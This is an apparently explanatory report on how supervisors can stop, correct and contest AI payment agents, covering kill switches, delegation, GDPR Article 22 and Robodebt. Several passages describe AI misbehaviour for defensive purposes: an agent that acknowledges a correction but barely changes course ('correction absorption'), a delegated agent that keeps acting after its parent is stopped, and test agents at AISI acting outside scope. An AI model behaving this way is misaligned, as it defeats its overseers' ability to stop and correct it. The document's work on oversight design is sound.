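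Written comments are better at showing why a rule misfires. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal patients that relied on diagnoses such as depression in a patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission. A nurse could identify that fault by typing "admitted for a hip operation, depression ten years ago".

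A supervisor's comment on an override has to reach someone with the power to change the system. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a border watchlist system in which border staff couldn't correct wrong records themselves. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, staff had no dedicated way to report errors, and the Home Office told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the team that had made corrections in the old system, but that team could no longer change the records.

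The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system a year later. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Staff had information worth reporting, but for a year they had no effective way to pass it on.

#### Asking for a sample of reasons later

A firm can also ask for reasons afterwards, and only for a sample of decisions. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and made a recommendation in 3.2% of those they reviewed. Doctors accepted 79% of the recommendations, so about 25 in every 1,000 reviews led to one being accepted. Such reviews may be worthwhile when a missed drug interaction could kill someone, but they would waste time on £90 invoices.

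A finance office could pick one payment in twenty at random, approvals included, and ask the clerk the next morning why she made that decision. She wouldn't know beforehand which payments would be picked, so she might think a little harder about each one. But she may have forgotten her real reason by then, or she may invent a better one after learning that the payment was fraudulent. The office should therefore ask before telling her the outcome.

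#### Explaining an emergency stop afterwards

Anyone who sees the agent sending money to the wrong accounts should stop it first and explain later. They could record "wrong account" with one tap, then give the full explanation by the end of the shift, while they still remember what was on the screen.

People may start to use an override when nothing is urgent. Hospital dispensing cabinets have an override that lets nurses take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent use in non-urgent cases. Suggested causes include queues at the cabinet and confusion about when the rules allow an override. One proposal is to tie each override to a medical indication, which could also help the hospital learn why nurses use it.

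A finance office can be more lenient about reasons for emergency stops, because they only hold a payment back. A clerk who wants to send an urgent payment without the usual check should normally give her reason first. If she stops a payment and hasn't explained why by the next morning, her supervisor should ask what she saw and accept "it looked wrong" as a first answer.

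## What makes an override take effect?

At 16:48 the invoice agent instructs the bank to pay the packaging supplier £18,400 at 18:00. It has already saved the new account in the supplier's record, entered the invoice in the ledger as paid, and assigned a second agent to pay the same supplier's two other invoices. At 16:52 the supervisor presses stop and his screen shows the agent as stopped, but the bank still makes the payment at 18:00.

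Stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system. An opinion article in Gulf News illustrates this with a similar hypothetical payment, which leaves the supervisor with five separate things to deal with.

| What the agent has left behind | What happens if only its process ends | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own process | It prepares no more payments, unless other software restarts it | A way to end it and keep it from restarting |
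| Two invoices with a second agent | The second agent pays them | A stop that reaches every agent and queued job working on the first one's behalf |
| A key that lets it instruct the bank | The key still works for any program with a copy | Somebody who can revoke the key |
| The £18,400 instruction | The bank pays at 18:00 | A cancellation that the bank accepts before then |
| The changed records | The new account and the word "paid" stay there | A correction to each entry |

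A supervisor has to carry out the steps of an override in a sensible order. If only the agent's key can cancel a payment, revoking that key first locks the supervisor out, so he needs his own login at the bank. If someone wipes the agent's files as a precaution, the firm may lose its only list of the jobs the agent handed off.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second is easier to stop if its authority depends on the first's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the unexpired permissions held along its chain of delegation. If the supervisor removes the first agent's permission to pay new accounts, the second agent loses it too. This works only if the software recalculates permissions before each action and the second agent has no bank key of its own.

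### Cancelling, compensating and restoring

Cancelling stops an action before it happens. The supervisor can ask the bank to drop the payment until 18:00, but he needs the payment's reference number and the bank needs enough time to act.

After 18:00 he can only compensate, which means taking a new action to offset the old one. The firm can ask its bank to request the money back, but the request may fail if the fraudster has already moved the money. If the invoice was genuine and only the account was false, the firm probably still owes the supplier £18,400 for the packaging.

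It is safer to correct the records individually and keep a history of the changes than to load last night's backup, which would remove the fraudulent account but also erase everything the clerks have entered since. The supervisor should reopen the invoice only after the bank confirms that the payment was cancelled, because otherwise the next payment run may pay it a second time. If he cancels the payment but doesn't reopen the invoice, the supplier won't get paid at all.

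### Enforcing the stop outside the agent

A "stop" that the supervisor types into the agent's chat window works only if the agent obeys it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, describes a failure called correction absorption, in which an agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does. Sahoo measures this by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the intended change. In a hypothetical scenario, a commander tells surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, a ratio of 0.4.

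Sahoo would certify a system that scores at least 0.9 on large corrections and 0.6 on moderate ones. That standard is too lenient for payments, because an agent that held 18 of 20 suspicious payments would score 0.9, and the £18,400 payment might be one of the two it sent.

An agent can also lose track of an order. During a long task, software may compress the earlier part of the conversation to make room for more, and an instruction never to pay a certain account may disappear. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations about this in August 2026. It suggests repeating critical instructions but also says that organisations shouldn't rely on prompts alone, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

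The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. That may require ending its process, restricting its network access and interrupting its connection to the model that runs it. The guidance also suggests that a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside world, can add credentials to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds them. The supervisor could then block one payee at the proxy, and the agent's payments to that payee would no longer reach the bank through it. If each agent also has its own identity, he can cut one off without logging the clerk out.

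Short-lived credentials limit the damage if an override fails. If a key expires after 15 minutes and the agent makes a payment every three minutes, it can make about five more payments before it has to request a new key. Expiry does not cancel instructions the bank has already received.

The controls may fail too. In the five-plane architecture, an action goes ahead only if every relevant control on the network, identity, device and data explicitly allows it, so a control that doesn't respond blocks the payment. In a test of the core software, each decision took less than ten microseconds, which is too short to matter to a finance office. The test didn't include a full system with live agents.

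The supervisor may not have access to any of these controls. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the company's chief information officer would press the button when the AI is part of the company's business software. Before signing the contract, a firm buying such software should find out whether its own staff can block a single payment late on a Friday or would have to call the vendor.

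### A stop narrow enough to use

A narrow stop is worth using on much weaker evidence than a broad one. If the supervisor can hold the £18,400 payment alone, a mistake costs £200. Holding it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 200 / 18,600, or about 1.1%. If he can stop it only by halting the agent, he also delays, say, 60 good payments at £200 each. The chance of fraud, p, then has to satisfy

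18,400p > 12,000 + 200(1 − p),

so he shouldn't press the button unless p is above about 66%. A supervisor who has only the broad stop and thinks there is a 30% chance of fraud would be right to let the payment go.

He still needs the broad stop for when the agent itself may be at fault. Between the two, he could remove its permission to pay new accounts or limit it to actions that the firm can reverse. Sahoo's framework has five such levels, from normal operation to a predefined safe state with no autonomous action. The software moves between them according to the lowest of six measures of human control, so high scores on the other measures can't offset a low one.

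### Checking that the stop worked

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, describes a hypothetical operator who suspends an agent's authority to redirect shipments. The screen shows an acknowledgment, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The article recommends checking an intervention against records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, and protecting those records from the AI. For the invoice supervisor, the best record is probably the bank's own list of pending payments, since a message from the agent saying "payment cancelled" is weak evidence that the payment was stopped.

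If the bank lists the payment as cancelled, the stop worked. If it lists the payment as pending, the supervisor has to try something else. If the bank's website is down, the supervisor can't tell whether the stop worked. The article argues for reducing the AI's permissions in that case until the evidence returns, even though there is no sign of trouble. Under a similar rule from Sahoo, an agent that misses a scheduled update to its human controller may take only reversible actions until someone restores contact.

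The supervisor has to notice the problem, decide what to do, deliver the order and confirm its effect, all within the time available. Drills should therefore record the slowest result as well as the average. If nine drills take two minutes each and the tenth takes forty, the average is under six minutes. Judged by that average, a supervisor with ten minutes left before the bank pays would seem to have enough time, but he would be too late about one time in ten. If the bank executes payments within seconds, no amount of practice will make him fast enough, and the firm has to set limits in advance.

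A firm can run the full test with penny payments between its own accounts, including a payment that the agent has passed to a second agent. It should repeat the test when it changes the model, adds a tool or widens a permission. Sahoo also proposes "control probes", which are small, inconsequential corrections that look like routine commands. For example, the supervisor might tell the agent to hold a routine payment for ten minutes, then check the bank's record to see whether it did. These probes take almost no effort, but an agent that obeys small corrections may still resist a large one.

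### The containment of 28 July 2026

*Incident Report* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, stopped its own agents. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of AISI's test systems. Within minutes, the team running the test began to review the agent's activity, and it found that the agent had acted outside the test's scope. The institute declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, adds that the institute disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day.

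The later review supports the team's decision to make the stop broad. The team had found one bad run when it declared the incident, but a search of all 122 runs over the following hours and days found out-of-scope actions in ten. Stopping only the first run could have left other bad runs going. A broad stop was also easier to accept because delaying a test does the institute relatively little harm, whereas a finance office that halts every payment soon gets complaints from its suppliers.

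The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so the institute took about three days to notice it and one hour to stop it. Stopping it in ten minutes instead would have made little difference. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI now plans to add real-time monitoring that can block actions during each evaluation. The NCSC's chief technology officer also concluded from recent incidents that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

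Ending the runs didn't remove what the agents had already left elsewhere. AISI worked with GitHub, the website where developers share code, to take that material down and notify the users affected. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it gives part of the credit to cautious people outside the institute, so the hour-long containment can't fully explain the outcome.

Gulf News reports that OpenAI pauses the relevant activity after its most severe alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is sensible because the pause happens even if nobody responds, but an invoice agent could send a lot of money in half an hour. A firm would do better to hold payments as soon as the alert comes and give the supervisor 30 minutes to release them.

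### Starting again

The invoice agent shouldn't simply continue from where it stopped. Its saved state may contain the fraudster's account and, if it dates from before 16:48, may still list the invoice as unpaid. Someone first has to compare the agent's log with the ledger and the bank's record, and check for scheduled jobs that are still active. The payment software should also give each invoice a unique reference and block a second payment for the same reference, in case that person misses something.

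The agent may also need to lose some of what it has learned. Sahoo proposes a partial reset, which returns only the disputed beliefs to neutral and rebuilds them from approved sources. The firm could clear the agent's memory of the new account and the letter announcing it, then reload the supplier's details from last year's contract. In the drone scenario, the drone gets a small test correction after its reset and scores 0.88. The commander then relaxes some restrictions, but normal operation returns only after the next scheduled check.

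A finance office could follow the same pattern. On the first morning the agent gets a new key that works only for accounts the firm has paid before, and the clerk approves each payment. If the agent's records match the bank's at the end of the day, the supervisor can restore more of its permissions, but should do so during office hours, when someone is there to notice a problem. The NCSC gives similar advice for first experiments with autonomous agents.

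Gulf News recommends agreeing before an incident who may stop an agent and who may approve its restart. If the agent pays invoices, the decision may otherwise fall to whoever is under the most pressure to pay suppliers. Clerks should also practise paying invoices by hand, because a firm that can't manage a day without the agent will be tempted to restart it too soon.

### When the clerk and the supervisor give different orders

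At 16:55 the clerk tells the agent to hold the packaging payment. At 17:10 the supervisor, who hasn't seen her message, types "pay everything due today". He has the right to release the payment, but he may not know that he is overruling the clerk.

The agent should keep holding that payment, make the others, and tell both the clerk and the supervisor about the conflict. It might write, "The clerk put this on hold at 16:55 because the man who answered couldn't name the last order. Do you want to release it?" If the supervisor says yes, he has made a decision about the clerk's objection. If instead the supervisor has held a payment and the clerk asks to send it, the agent should leave the hold in place and pass the request to him as information.

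AI developers publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow, but these rules are mostly about companies. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the "operator" (usually a business) gets more trust than the "users" who talk to its product, and Anthropic gets the most. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the "developer" (again usually a business), then the user's. The clerk and the supervisor would typically both be users, so neither ranking puts the supervisor above the clerk.

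Under the Model Spec, a later instruction generally replaces a conflicting earlier one of the same rank. In the finance office, this could mean that the agent obeys whoever typed last, even a clerk who wants to undo her supervisor's hold. Anthropic's constitution lets the business tell Claude which users have authority over which matters. When a business's own instructions conflict, the constitution tells Claude to follow the more cautious one. A firm could extend that principle to its staff by instructing the agent that a hold from anyone stands until the supervisor releases that particular payment. The payment software should also enforce this, in case the agent gets it wrong.

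In Sahoo's framework for disagreements between a person and an agent, the agent reports its confidence, flags where it disagrees and presents its evidence. It then defers to an explicit override unless obeying would break a hard-coded safety limit. If the supervisor releases the £18,400, the agent should tell him that the name on the account doesn't match the supplier's, then send the payment if he insists. This gives him a chance to change his mind without giving the agent a veto.

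#### Who is speaking?

All of this assumes the message came from the supervisor. An email that says "finance director here, please release the packaging payment" doesn't prove that, because the fraudster could have written it. A release should therefore come through the payment software, from someone who has logged in personally. A second agent's message that "the supervisor approved this" isn't enough either. When an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Anthropic's constitution treats the message as a report that somebody approved, which Claude may still need to check.

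Stopping a payment can require less proof than releasing one, because a forged release could cost the firm £18,400 and a forged stop about £200. The agent can hold the payment when a caller merely claims to be from the supplier, and the clerk can check afterwards. Someone could abuse this by stopping every payment, so a stop from an unverified person should hold only one payment for an hour or two and alert the clerk. The firm also needs a stricter rule for stopping payments that can't wait, such as the midnight tax payment.

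### What governments have proposed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. It would cover a company only if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, makes it available to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change these definitions.

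The Secretary could order such measures after a "covered incident", which includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve its records and the model, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means, much as the invoice supervisor should check the bank's record instead of the agent's message. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

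Under the bill, the Secretary must also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, describes shutdown as a last resort.

A finance firm that only uses an agent to pay its bills wouldn't be a covered company, and the bill gives its supervisor no right to stop anything, though he would be among the people to notify. His agent could stop during a payment run because of an incident at another customer, which is one more reason to have clerks who can pay by hand. Interfering with "a lawful instruction to shut down" a covered system also counts as an incident. That might include an agent that resists the supervisor's order, but the bill doesn't specify whose instructions it means.

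The sponsors introduced the bill in July 2026, and the IT Brew article, written after 28 September, still describes it as a proposal. The article also mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, with an "emergency button" for AI systems.

California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2026 executive order asks experts to recommend safeguards, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that they work, according to Gulf News. As described there, the order doesn't yet require anything of companies that use agents or of their supervisors.

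The NCSC's guidance applies much more directly to the finance office, because it addresses organisations that build or operate autonomous agents. For higher-risk uses, it recommends naming the individuals or groups responsible for an agent, monitoring the agent in real time and keeping people able to intervene. The firm decides whether to name the clerk, the supervisor or somebody in IT. But the guidance is advisory, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Binding rules may follow in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, the AI minister expects the bill to include protections against AI risks, with a focus on reporting incidents.

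## How can an automated action or an override be contested?

Suppose the invoice agent flags a self-employed designer as a fraud risk. The firm holds her £2,400 invoice and removes her from its list of suppliers. She has no stop button and can't see the agent's log, and she may not know that an agent was involved. To contest the decision (dispute it formally and get a review), she has to find out about it, understand the reason well enough to answer it, and reach somebody who didn't make the decision but can change it.

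The clerk might also want to contest the supervisor's override if he blocked the payment even though she had cleared the designer.

### Two different complaints

The designer needs a way to appeal that she can start herself and that eventually leads outside the firm, to a regulator or a court. Escalation inside the firm doesn't replace this. An agent escalates when it is unsure or when a rule requires it, so an agent that is confidently wrong about her may never escalate her case. If the case does reach the supervisor, he hears from the agent and the clerk but not from the designer, who doesn't know there is anything to answer. He also works for the firm, which may prefer losing one small supplier to taking a risk.

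The clerk needs a less formal process. She should be able to take the dispute to someone other than the supervisor without penalty, and before the payment goes out if the bank can't recall it. A review after the payment can still establish that she objected, so that she isn't blamed for the supervisor's decision.

Settling one complaint may not settle the other. A reviewer could resolve the clerk's complaint by deciding that the supervisor's hold was reasonable given what he knew, but the designer would still be waiting to be paid for genuine work.

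### A procedure, step by step

| Step | For the designer | For the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An email on the day of the hold, explaining that software flagged her invoice | A message that the supervisor has reversed her decision |
| A reason she can dispute | "Your bank account changed twice in a month" | "Three other suppliers moved to the same bank this week" |
| The record | The account details and dates that the agent used | The agent's log and the supervisor's note |
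| Suspension | She stays on the supplier list during the review, but the money waits | The payment waits, whichever of them wants to send it |
| Reviewer | A manager who took no part in the decision | The finance director or an auditor |
| Deadline | Five working days | Before the payment is due |
| Remedy | Payment, and compensation for losses caused by the delay | A new decision if there is still time, and a correct record of who decided what |
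| Similar cases | The firm rechecks everyone it blocked for the same reason | The firm changes a rule that keeps causing the same dispute |

Green points out that people subject to automated decisions often receive no notice of them and can't properly inspect or challenge them.

If the firm tells the designer that the changed account was the problem, she can send a letter from her bank. If the firm worries that the same message would help a fraudster avoid detection, it could give the designer the facts about her own account and show the full detection rule only to the reviewer.

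*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) draws similar requirements from public submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework. The submissions called for notification, an explanation that gives people grounds for a challenge, and an accessible process. Most treated contesting as something that happens after the decision, like an appeal. According to *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), most research does too.

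In research on "contestability by design", *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) cites Almada's argument that people should be able to intervene while developers are still building a system. The paper also describes a framework of five system features and six development practices, drawn from a literature review. In this framework, contestable AI is open to human intervention throughout its life. At the time, nobody had validated the framework, and it gave practitioners little guidance on how to apply it.

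The finance office's software should save the data behind each flag when it raises the flag, because a reviewer may be unable to reconstruct it a month later. It should also let the firm find everyone the same rule affected. Before launch, the firm could ask a few suppliers to contest a fake flag and see where they get stuck.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the design of the process for contesting a decision matters because it affects how fair and satisfactory people find it. A firm shouldn't rely on those perceptions alone, though, since people might give good ratings to a courteous reviewer who rejects every valid complaint.

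### What EU law gives the person affected

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

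If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards. The company normally has one month to tell her what it has done about her request, and can take up to two more months if the request is complex.

Removing a designer who earns most of her income from the firm probably affects her significantly, but holding one invoice for two days probably doesn't. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so if the packaging supplier is a company, it has no rights under Article 22 and would have to rely on its contract.

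#### When a human approval takes a decision outside Article 22

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person really makes the decision, the designer has no right to contest it under that article.

| What the human does | Does Article 22 apply to a decision with significant effects? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent blocks suppliers by itself | Yes |
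| Clicks "approve" on every block without considering the case | Very probably, because the approval has no influence |
| Reads the file, considers the designer's side and can lift the block | Probably not |
| Decides, but relies heavily on a score from another company | The score itself can count as the automated decision |

Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, warns companies against "fabricating human involvement". The human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A routine signature therefore shouldn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR, but the person affected may have trouble finding out that the signature was routine.

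Courts can judge the same human approval differently, as a Dutch case shows. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved in the decisions, but two years later the appeal court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

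The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA about her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that only lenders made decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the lender might be unable to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

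The court didn't set a percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

Article 22 also gives firms an incentive to add a conscientious human reviewer, because the people affected then lose their right under the article to contest decisions. Such a reviewer may improve the decisions but can still be wrong, so firms should offer the same appeal with or without one.

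#### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 of the GDPR, which covers access to personal data, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the designer how different data would have changed the result, for example "we would have paid if your account had stayed the same for 90 days". If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

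Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, including those for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. It doesn't entitle her to a new decision, and it probably doesn't cover an invoice agent.

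Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. The postponement of the high-risk rules concerns sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it has arguably applied since August. But section 1 contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The postponement also covers the Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case, and without that notice many won't know to ask for an explanation.

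#### What may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change in its first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

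A later draft, from May (Council of the EU, 2026), reopened the question. It appears to keep people's rights not to be subject to automated decisions, to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. But its explanatory text would let a company automate a contract decision even if a human could have made it. More people would then face automated decisions, though they could still contest them.

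The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the position and doesn't mention Article 22. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). So the existing Article 22 still applies.

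The Commission's proposal could also make it harder to get evidence. Six Uber drivers used their right of access to ask how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings, and in 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose some of this. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue, in a study reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, that under the proposal an employer could resist such a request by claiming that the worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's May draft looks narrower, because the company would have to demonstrate that the worker's intention was abusive.

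Britain has already changed its version of the law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Companies may make such decisions in more circumstances than before, but people keep the right to contest them.

### Robodebt

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019, using a calculation that couldn't establish that they owed anything. The calculation was simple arithmetic, not AI. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

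Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread the total evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her real income was $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing afterwards. Averaging showed $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have concealed $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

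Under Robodebt, a welfare recipient could dispute a debt, first with the department and then before a tribunal. But she had to prove what she had earned, sometimes with payslips from several years before. Previously, staff had often obtained payroll information from employers. If she didn't reply, the department could use her average income to calculate the debt, and it often added a 10% penalty. Legally, the government had to establish the debt before demanding the money.

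Some people didn't know there was anything to dispute. Deanna Amato learned of her alleged debt of about $2,750 only when the government took her tax refund in 2019, because its letters had gone to old addresses. After she sued, the department obtained better information about her earnings and calculated that she owed $1.48.

Frontline staff could do little to correct the scheme. The software matched the records and calculated many of the debts without anyone checking them, and managers told staff to direct people to the online system. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department in writing that the process was producing wrong debts. But she had no right to an independent decision on her objection, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

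The scheme also continued despite legal warnings. In 2014, before it began, government lawyers advised that averaging income this way wasn't consistent with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an averaged income couldn't by itself prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily learn of them. In 2018 an outside law firm also questioned the scheme's legality, but its advice was never finalised.

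In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded Amato's case. The Federal Court later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

Robodebt had an appeal procedure, and some people who used it won, but it lacked the last step in the table, the correction of similar cases. A government that cancels the debts of those who win and keeps collecting from everyone else can continue an unlawful scheme for years. The Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, plain-language explanations, and independent scrutiny of the rules and algorithms. It also wanted the department to identify tribunal decisions with wider significance.

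A finance office could repeat the mistake about proof on a small scale by asking the designer to prove that she isn't a fraudster, or by treating her silence as a confession. It may reasonably ask her for a letter from her bank, which she can get more easily than the firm can. If she doesn't answer, the firm can keep holding the money while it investigates, but it still has no evidence of fraud.

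### What contesting costs

Reviews take staff time. Suppose the agent blocks 200 suppliers a year, 30 of them contest the block, and each review takes two hours at £40 an hour, for a total of £2,400. If ten of the 30 suppliers are right and each wrongful block would have cost the supplier £1,000, the reviews prevent £10,000 of losses. If the firm then rechecks similar cases and finds another 20 suppliers with the same problem, the total losses prevented rise to £30,000, before subtracting the cost of rechecking.

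However, the firm pays for the reviews, while the suppliers get most of the benefit. The firm may therefore offer a worse procedure than the one that would be best for everyone, which is a good argument for a legal right to contest.

Some people will contest decisions they know to be correct. If every appeal suspends a demand for payment, a debtor can appeal just to gain time. A fraudster can also contest the hold on his own invoice. So an appeal should prevent an action that is hard to reverse but shouldn't release any money. Under the GDPR, a company may refuse or charge for a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it must show that the request is so. In its May draft, the Council of the EU gives an example of abuse in which a person makes a request and then offers to withdraw it in return for some benefit.

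The clerk could also overuse her right to appeal. If reviewers reject nearly all of her appeals, the finance director should find out why before limiting that right. She may have poor judgment, or the reviewers may see only what the supervisor saw.

A right to contest also mainly helps people who know how to use it. A designer with an accountant and free time will probably do better than one who struggles to read English and works nights. A phone number in the notice would help the second designer, as would letting a friend or a union act for her. Rechecking similar cases helps more, because it reaches people who never complain.

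### Why few complaints prove little

Suppose an agent wrongly blocks 1,000 people. Of these, 600 read the notice, 300 of those realise that the decision is wrong, 120 find out how to contest it, and 48 think it worth the trouble and complain. If the firm then moves the complaint form to a part of its website that only half as many people find, it gets 24 complaints. A manager could report that complaints have halved, although the agent has wrongly blocked just as many people.

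Robodebt is an example of this gap. Hundreds of thousands of people paid, but their payments aren't evidence that they owed the money. Someone who threw away her payslips years ago may think she has no way to answer an authoritative-looking letter from the government.

The share of complaints that succeed is more informative, but people who complain may have unusually strong cases, so the firm also has to check decisions that nobody contested. If it reviews a random 200 of 10,000 uncontested decisions and finds eight wrong, its best estimate is that 400 of the 10,000 are wrong, with a plausible range of about 170 to 770.

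Appeals by clerks are just as hard to interpret. A supervisor whose overrides nobody contests may have excellent judgment, or his clerks may be afraid of him. An auditor could pick twenty of his overrides at random and ask the clerks in private whether they agreed.
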